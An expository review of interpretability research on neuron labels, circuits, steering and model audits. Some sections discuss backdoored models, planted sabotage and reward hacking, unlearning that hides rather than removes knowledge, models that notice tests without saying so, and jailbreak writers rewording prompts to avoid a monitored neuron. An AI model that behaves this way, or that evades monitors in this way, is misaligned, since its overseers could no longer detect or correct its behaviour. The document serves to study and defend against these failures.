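The comparison with trained networks is imperfect because the chip loads its games from memory and contains nothing about Donkey Kong. A network's information about bedrooms is stored in its weights, and training can give a unit a special role in recognising them. If removing a unit harms only a few classes, it is therefore more reasonable to suspect that the unit is specialised than it would be for a part of the chip. Researchers can also give a network inputs that need only one operation. Jonas and Kording agree that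 their removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single calculation.

Even so, a mistake like the Donkey Kong transistor is easy to make when studying a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that 28 neurons in one layer of a Llama model, 0.2% of the layer's total, matter for addition. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for sums with months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. A researcher who had tested only questions about weekdays could have found 15 "weekday neurons", and removing them would have seemed to confirm the label. The better explanation is that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition for all these tasks.

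### Tracing a circuit

To explain a behaviour, researchers try to find its circuit, the set of units and connections that produce it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

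For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributes to the model's preference for the right verb, *m*:

contribution ≈ (activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered one) × slope

The slope is how much *m* changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2 higher for "parents" than for "parent", and the slope is 0.3, its estimated contribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. To make the slopes more reliable, the researchers calculated them on a version of the model with simpler, linear steps. They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions and tested that selection on the original model.

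The test has two parts. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit works alone, with all other neurons fixed at their average activations. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit's neurons are fixed instead:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

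Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and the model with no neurons scores it 1 point above. If the gap is 4.6 points with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the gap is 3 points with the circuit removed, its completeness is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The circuit alone can therefore produce most of the effect, but the other neurons can produce half of it without the circuit.

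About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, which weakens the case for training autoencoders first. But this test holds only neurons fixed. The attention layers, which move information between words, still work as usual, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

A count of interpretable units doesn't show how the units work together. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Nobody can read that many connections as an explanation of one rule of grammar, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

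For a more readable example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer.

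These results are good evidence that the model takes an intermediate step through Texas. They are weaker evidence that the six groups describe the whole process, since 234 of the traced neurons are not in any group. The groups match those from an earlier study of a different model, but Arora and colleagues were replicating that study and knew what to look for.

The circuit also makes some labels easier to understand. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". That description might be accurate, but nobody would guess from it that the neuron helps answer a question about Texas. When a model spreads a fact over many related neurons, dozens of them may have sensible labels, and only the connections show which ones supply the answer.

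### Reading the weights

A circuit explains how a model handles one kind of input. Some researchers hope to read a model's weights like a computer program. This would explain how its units affect one another on every input. Turner, Wu and Batson tried this with a one-layer language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026).

Units in such a model mostly communicate through the running total. One unit adds to it along some direction, and another reads from it along a different direction. The overlap between the two directions gives the strength of the connection, known as a virtual weight. The running total has only 256 numbers, far fewer than the units that use it. Many directions therefore overlap, as in superposition, and connect unrelated units. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant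 or harmful to the model's behaviour.

One clear example is how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the next token should be "E". The largest direct connection from "IN" instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, but other parts of the model outweigh this connection. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a bad label can't explain the confusion.

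In another case, a feature was active mainly on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs came from a token's position in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects added up to a nearly constant amount, so position had little net effect. Someone who looked only at the direct connections would have wrongly concluded that the feature depends mainly on position.

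Turner and colleagues looked for the connections that matter by measuring how much each one changes the output (its effectiveness) and whether removing it makes predictions worse (its helpfulness). Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The large majority of the most effective connections were helpful.

But the model's 2.9 million weights had become about 331 million virtual weights, one for every pair of units. Deleting 85% of them still leaves nearly 50 million, about 17 times the model's original number of weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would need fewer connections. The change of vocabulary in modular multiplication is a precedent, though nobody has found an equivalent for this model.

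### Matching a simple account to a complicated network

A readable explanation of a network has to leave out most of the details, and causal abstraction is a criterion for when that is acceptable. A simple account is a causal abstraction of a network if each quantity in the account corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the quantity has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change to that part. For example, "it adds two numbers" is a good abstraction of thousands of transistor events in a chip if the chip behaves as described, even when we interfere with it.

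A simple account of the 12-hour clock network might be that it works out the total, then outputs it. The total for 10 and 3 is 1, and the total for 4 and 5 is 9. To test the account, we run the network on 10 and 3 but replace the activations that represent the total with those from 4 and 5. If the account is right, the network now outputs 9. Researchers use this method, called an interchange intervention, on single units, but here it tests a whole explanation.

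A network could pass this test whether it adds angles or averages points, since both methods eventually represent the total. Passing shows that the network computes the total, but not how it does so. To distinguish the two methods, the account has to include the earlier steps.

Even then, more than one explanation may fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can support several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This is true whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

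Studies have also reached different explanations of networks trained to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to these tasks. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the permutations into groups. Finding a small circuit that performs well doesn't prove that the computation is understood either. Turner and colleagues cite work by Drori in which small, interpretable circuits were unfaithful to what the model computes.

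McCracken and colleagues propose a more general account of modular addition that includes the rival accounts as special cases. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets for several frequencies overlap most at the right answer. In an exact version of this idea, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same plan, much as two programs can use the same search method but store their data differently. From this account, they also predicted that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this in several kinds of network.

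A more general account of how a network works predicts fewer details. Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly the outputs of their two networks depend on the distance between the inputs, and found a large difference between the two. Predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong requires that detail, even if the same general account describes both networks.

Sun and Toneva propose treating two interpretations as the same when every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate whether this holds. They make variants of a network by changing parts that don't affect the task. If the first network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the second network, and the same is true with the two networks swapped, they probably share an interpretation. A score of 1 means that the method can't tell the two networks apart,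 and 0 means that it always can.

They tested this on networks they had programmed by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 between two sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program. They then compared language models on completing sentences with the right name. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between models from different families. This agrees with earlier studies that traced the circuits by hand.

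The method could save researchers some work by letting them interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that matches it. But Sun and Toneva relied on those earlier studies to know which parts of the language models they could safely change to make the variants. The method also compares two networks without identifying what either does, so it can't show which of two explanations of the same network is right. For that, researchers need an input or an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. With Clock and Pizza, they could use a pair of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, where averaging the points gives almost no signal but adding the angles still works.

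## Predicting and changing behaviour with the labels

Researchers can test labels on single units in the same way as rival explanations of a circuit. If a neuron's label is "requests for malicious code", the neuron should activate on new requests of that kind, and increasing its activation should change what the model writes. Either prediction could be wrong, but a count of interpretable units stays the same whatever the model does next, so it can't be tested this way.

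A correct prediction isn't enough, though, since people can often predict a language model's behaviour without looking inside it. Suppose that someone uses labels to predict which of 100 dangerous requests a model will refuse, and gets 90 right. If another person gets 90 right just by reading the requests, the labels have added nothing. The quantity that matters is

gain from the labels = score with the labels − score with the best alternative

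The alternative may be the prompt alone, the model's outputs, or a simpler tool such as keyword search. Both methods should get the same computing time and the same number of labelled examples, because their ranking can depend on either. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report measures how well descriptions predict when a neuron fires, not how well they predict what the model will do.

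### Detecting harmful text

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other tools in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

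This is good evidence for the labels because Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons by their labels before testing them, so bad labels would have produced bad detectors. If they had instead tried every neuron on harmful and harmless texts and kept the best, some would probably have done well by luck, whatever their labels. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons chosen by older descriptions mostly did little better than random groups. The newer labels may be better, but harmful text is also a broader target than the concepts in that experiment, so roughly correct labels may be enough.

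Losing to a trained classifier is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems. A simple classifier adds up the activations of all the neurons in a layer, with weights that it learns from examples:

score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ

A detector made from one neuron uses the classifier's formula with one weight set to 1 and the rest to 0. Given enough examples, training can find those weights or better ones, so the classifier should outperform the detector on texts like those examples, even if the neuron's label is perfect.

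The classifier's advantage depends on having the right examples. If all the harmful examples came from a single website, the classifier might learn to detect that site's style. For a new kind of misuse there may be no examples, whereas someone can look up a relevant neuron immediately.

Without examples, people can also ask a language model whether a text is harmful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found this a reasonable baseline when computing time isn't limited. Probes did substantially better when they had enough training data. Neurons chosen by their labels should therefore be most useful when both examples and computing time are scarce, because the model computes their activations anyway.

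The same study found that when computing time is limited, probes trained on sparse autoencoder features do better than probes trained on the raw activations. This is an exception to a run of poor results for sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported negative results for them on practical tasks outside interpretability. In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year and now tried to solve safety problems directly and measure its progress on them.

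These comparisons provide more evidence about autoencoders than about labels. A probe trained on features uses their activations and doesn't need their labels, so it could succeed even if nobody could interpret the features. It could also fail even if every label were correct, because the autoencoder might have lost information that the task requires.

Developers have built several detectors for practical use that don't depend on labelled units. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, describes monitoring systems that combine probes with classifiers to cut computing costs and errors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a reward, and that probes detect it in real time. Goodfire trained probes for this task, although it also claimed that most neurons are readable.

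### Steering

To steer a model, researchers add a direction *v* to the running total *h* while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A neuron always adds some multiple of its output vector *w*, so using *w* as the direction is like making the neuron more active. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors, which need no further training, steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

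How impressive this is depends on how good the trained methods are. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a large benchmark for comparing steering methods, and found that even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. Developers already control models through prompts and further training. If one sentence in the prompt has the same effect as changing a neuron, the neuron may still interest scientists, but it is no better for controlling the model.

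Steering can also cause damage that doesn't show up in tests of the intended behaviour. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened features connected with refusal in a small model, Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted more attempts to get around its safety training, including difficult ones spread over several messages, but steering could lower its scores on general benchmarks. Either the features had roles beyond refusal, or strengthening them disturbed other parts of the model.

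Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed that successful steering doesn't establish what a direction means. The hypothesis is that each high-level concept has its own direction in a model's activations. In its usual version, a larger steering strength α means more of the same concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. But Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks, each at a different strength. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one.

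Someone who tested Hewitt's first vector at only one strength could give it a label that fits perfectly at that strength but is wrong at the other three. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the result shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens with a model's own neurons. The objection applies less to Shone and Dunlap's neurons, which were chosen by their labels rather than by their success at steering. Even so, a label is more convincing if it predicts the effect at several strengths.

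Changing a network's behaviour does not always require labelled units, as a recent attempt to improve a small model's mathematics shows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which a widely read blog post presented as a new way of programming networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit amounts to steering. Astra read the small model's answers and confirmed that the model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra then wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction that isolates looping, and built that direction into the weights.

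The equivalence follows from a line of algebra. Suppose a layer multiplies its neurons' activations *x* by a table of weights W. Adding the product of a direction *d* and a list of numbers *s* to the table gives

(W + dsᵀ)x = Wx + (s·x)d

The first term is the layer's ordinary output, and the second is a multiple of *d*. The multiplier, s·x, depends on the current activations. Wang and colleagues improved the result further by training the part that sets the multiplier.

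Astra did need to understand that the model was looping and that looping made it get fewer answers right, but it learned this from the model's outputs. It could then build the direction from examples, without knowing which neurons cause a loop or how.

Conversely, a direction that helps detect a behaviour sometimes does not control it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes can detect when a model with a backdoor is about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's report and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. It worked no better than random directions.

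A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues used different models from Anthropic's, so the other direction may have failed partly because it didn't transfer. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

### Searching for planted behaviour

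An audit can test whether labels help people discover something they weren't already looking for. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and an auditor who doesn't know the flaw tries to find it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether the auditor's answer is right.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such a model with the same neuron in the original model, before the extra training. The flaws in their models were of three kinds, backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The neurons helped the auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that start from the weights.

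They found that the extra training reuses functions that neurons already had. This may be why labels are useful here, since a neuron's old label can still describe what it does in the altered model. For example, if training for a hidden loyalty to one company mostly changed neurons with labels about advertising, the auditor would have a good first guess at what the training did. But the method needs the original model for comparison, so it would not reveal a flaw that was already there.

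The most informative result concerns unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget material about cyberattacks. These models score lower on questions about it, but their analysis of the neurons indicated that most of the methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it, apparently through mechanisms like a backdoor. Someone who saw only the outputs might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. If it is only hidden, some input or internal change should bring the answers back, which others can test.

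Testing an auditing method on one planted flaw can't show how reliable the method is. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Even with that many models, chance could explain the difference if auditors with neuron labels solved 34 and other auditors solved 28. A fair trial would also give both groups equally good agents and the same amount of time.

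Auditors without labels may do well. Anthropic also tested whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the audits caught the models whose sabotage was overt, but people had to read the transcripts because automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage. Patient reading of a model's behaviour is therefore a serious alternative to any method that relies on labels.

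Some of the best results in audits come from a tool that has no units to count. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn a full list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and another to turn the text back into activations. They trained the pair to make the final activations match the originals, and measured the match as

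share reproduced = 1 − (average squared error / total variation)

This rose from about 0.3–0.4 after preliminary training to 0.6–0.8 in the finished versions. AI agents with these explanations did better than the baselines at finding the root cause of a planted misalignment. Unlike agents in earlier work, they could succeed without the data that had caused the misalignment.

The explanations are not always true, because the training rewards any text from which the second model can rebuild the activations, even if that text is false. For example, an explanation for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes, and trust a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

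They also tested whether an explanation could guide a change in behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to describe a mouse and cheese, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The explanation had identified something that influences the rhyme, but not everything needed to replace one plan with another.

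The tool has also helped find the cause of a flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. People could confirm this cause in the data even if some of the explanations' claims were wrong.

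### Unfamiliar text

Most labels come from ordinary text, and researchers usually test them on more ordinary text. The surprising inputs that testingthewaters proposes would challenge the labels in several ways.

One kind contains a pattern that the model can learn only from the prompt. The researcher could invent a system with random rules and a hidden state, list some recent observations of it, and ask the model for the next one. Labels might help very little here. If a prompt uses "lamp" to mean "turn left", a neuron labelled "lamp" may fire at the right word without showing what the model will do with it. To predict the answer, a person would need to know how the model's parts work together to learn new rules.

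Gibberish and odd tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made earlier language models behave strangely, would also test the labels on combinations of neuron values that may never have occurred in the text from which researchers wrote them. testingthewaters also suggests using the documents with which developers shape a model's character, because training may give these texts unusual weight.

Prompts written to get around safety training are the hardest case for a detector because their writers can adapt to it. Someone who learns that a developer is monitoring a particular neuron can look for wording that leaves it inactive. A trained classifier has the same weakness, so it is useful to compare how much accuracy each loses when the text changes from familiar to hostile. For example, a neuron that falls from 80% to 75% may be a better choice than a classifier that falls from 95% to 60%.

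Audits of altered models already test labels on some unfamiliar behaviour, because a planted backdoor can make a model do things that the original never did. But in their survey, Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether present methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

Reading a model's outputs, the alternative to using labels, may also be becoming a less reliable way to predict its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team had turned from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable parts to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If less of a model's thinking appears in its outputs, people who read only the outputs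 will predict its behaviour less well, and even an imperfect tool for examining its internals could add more.

Unwritten thoughts are also the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their explanations to look for cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can observe that belief directly, so they tested whether the signal changed as expected. It appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. This supports their interpretation, but a tool that only detected how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern, and a person could judge that by reading the prompt.
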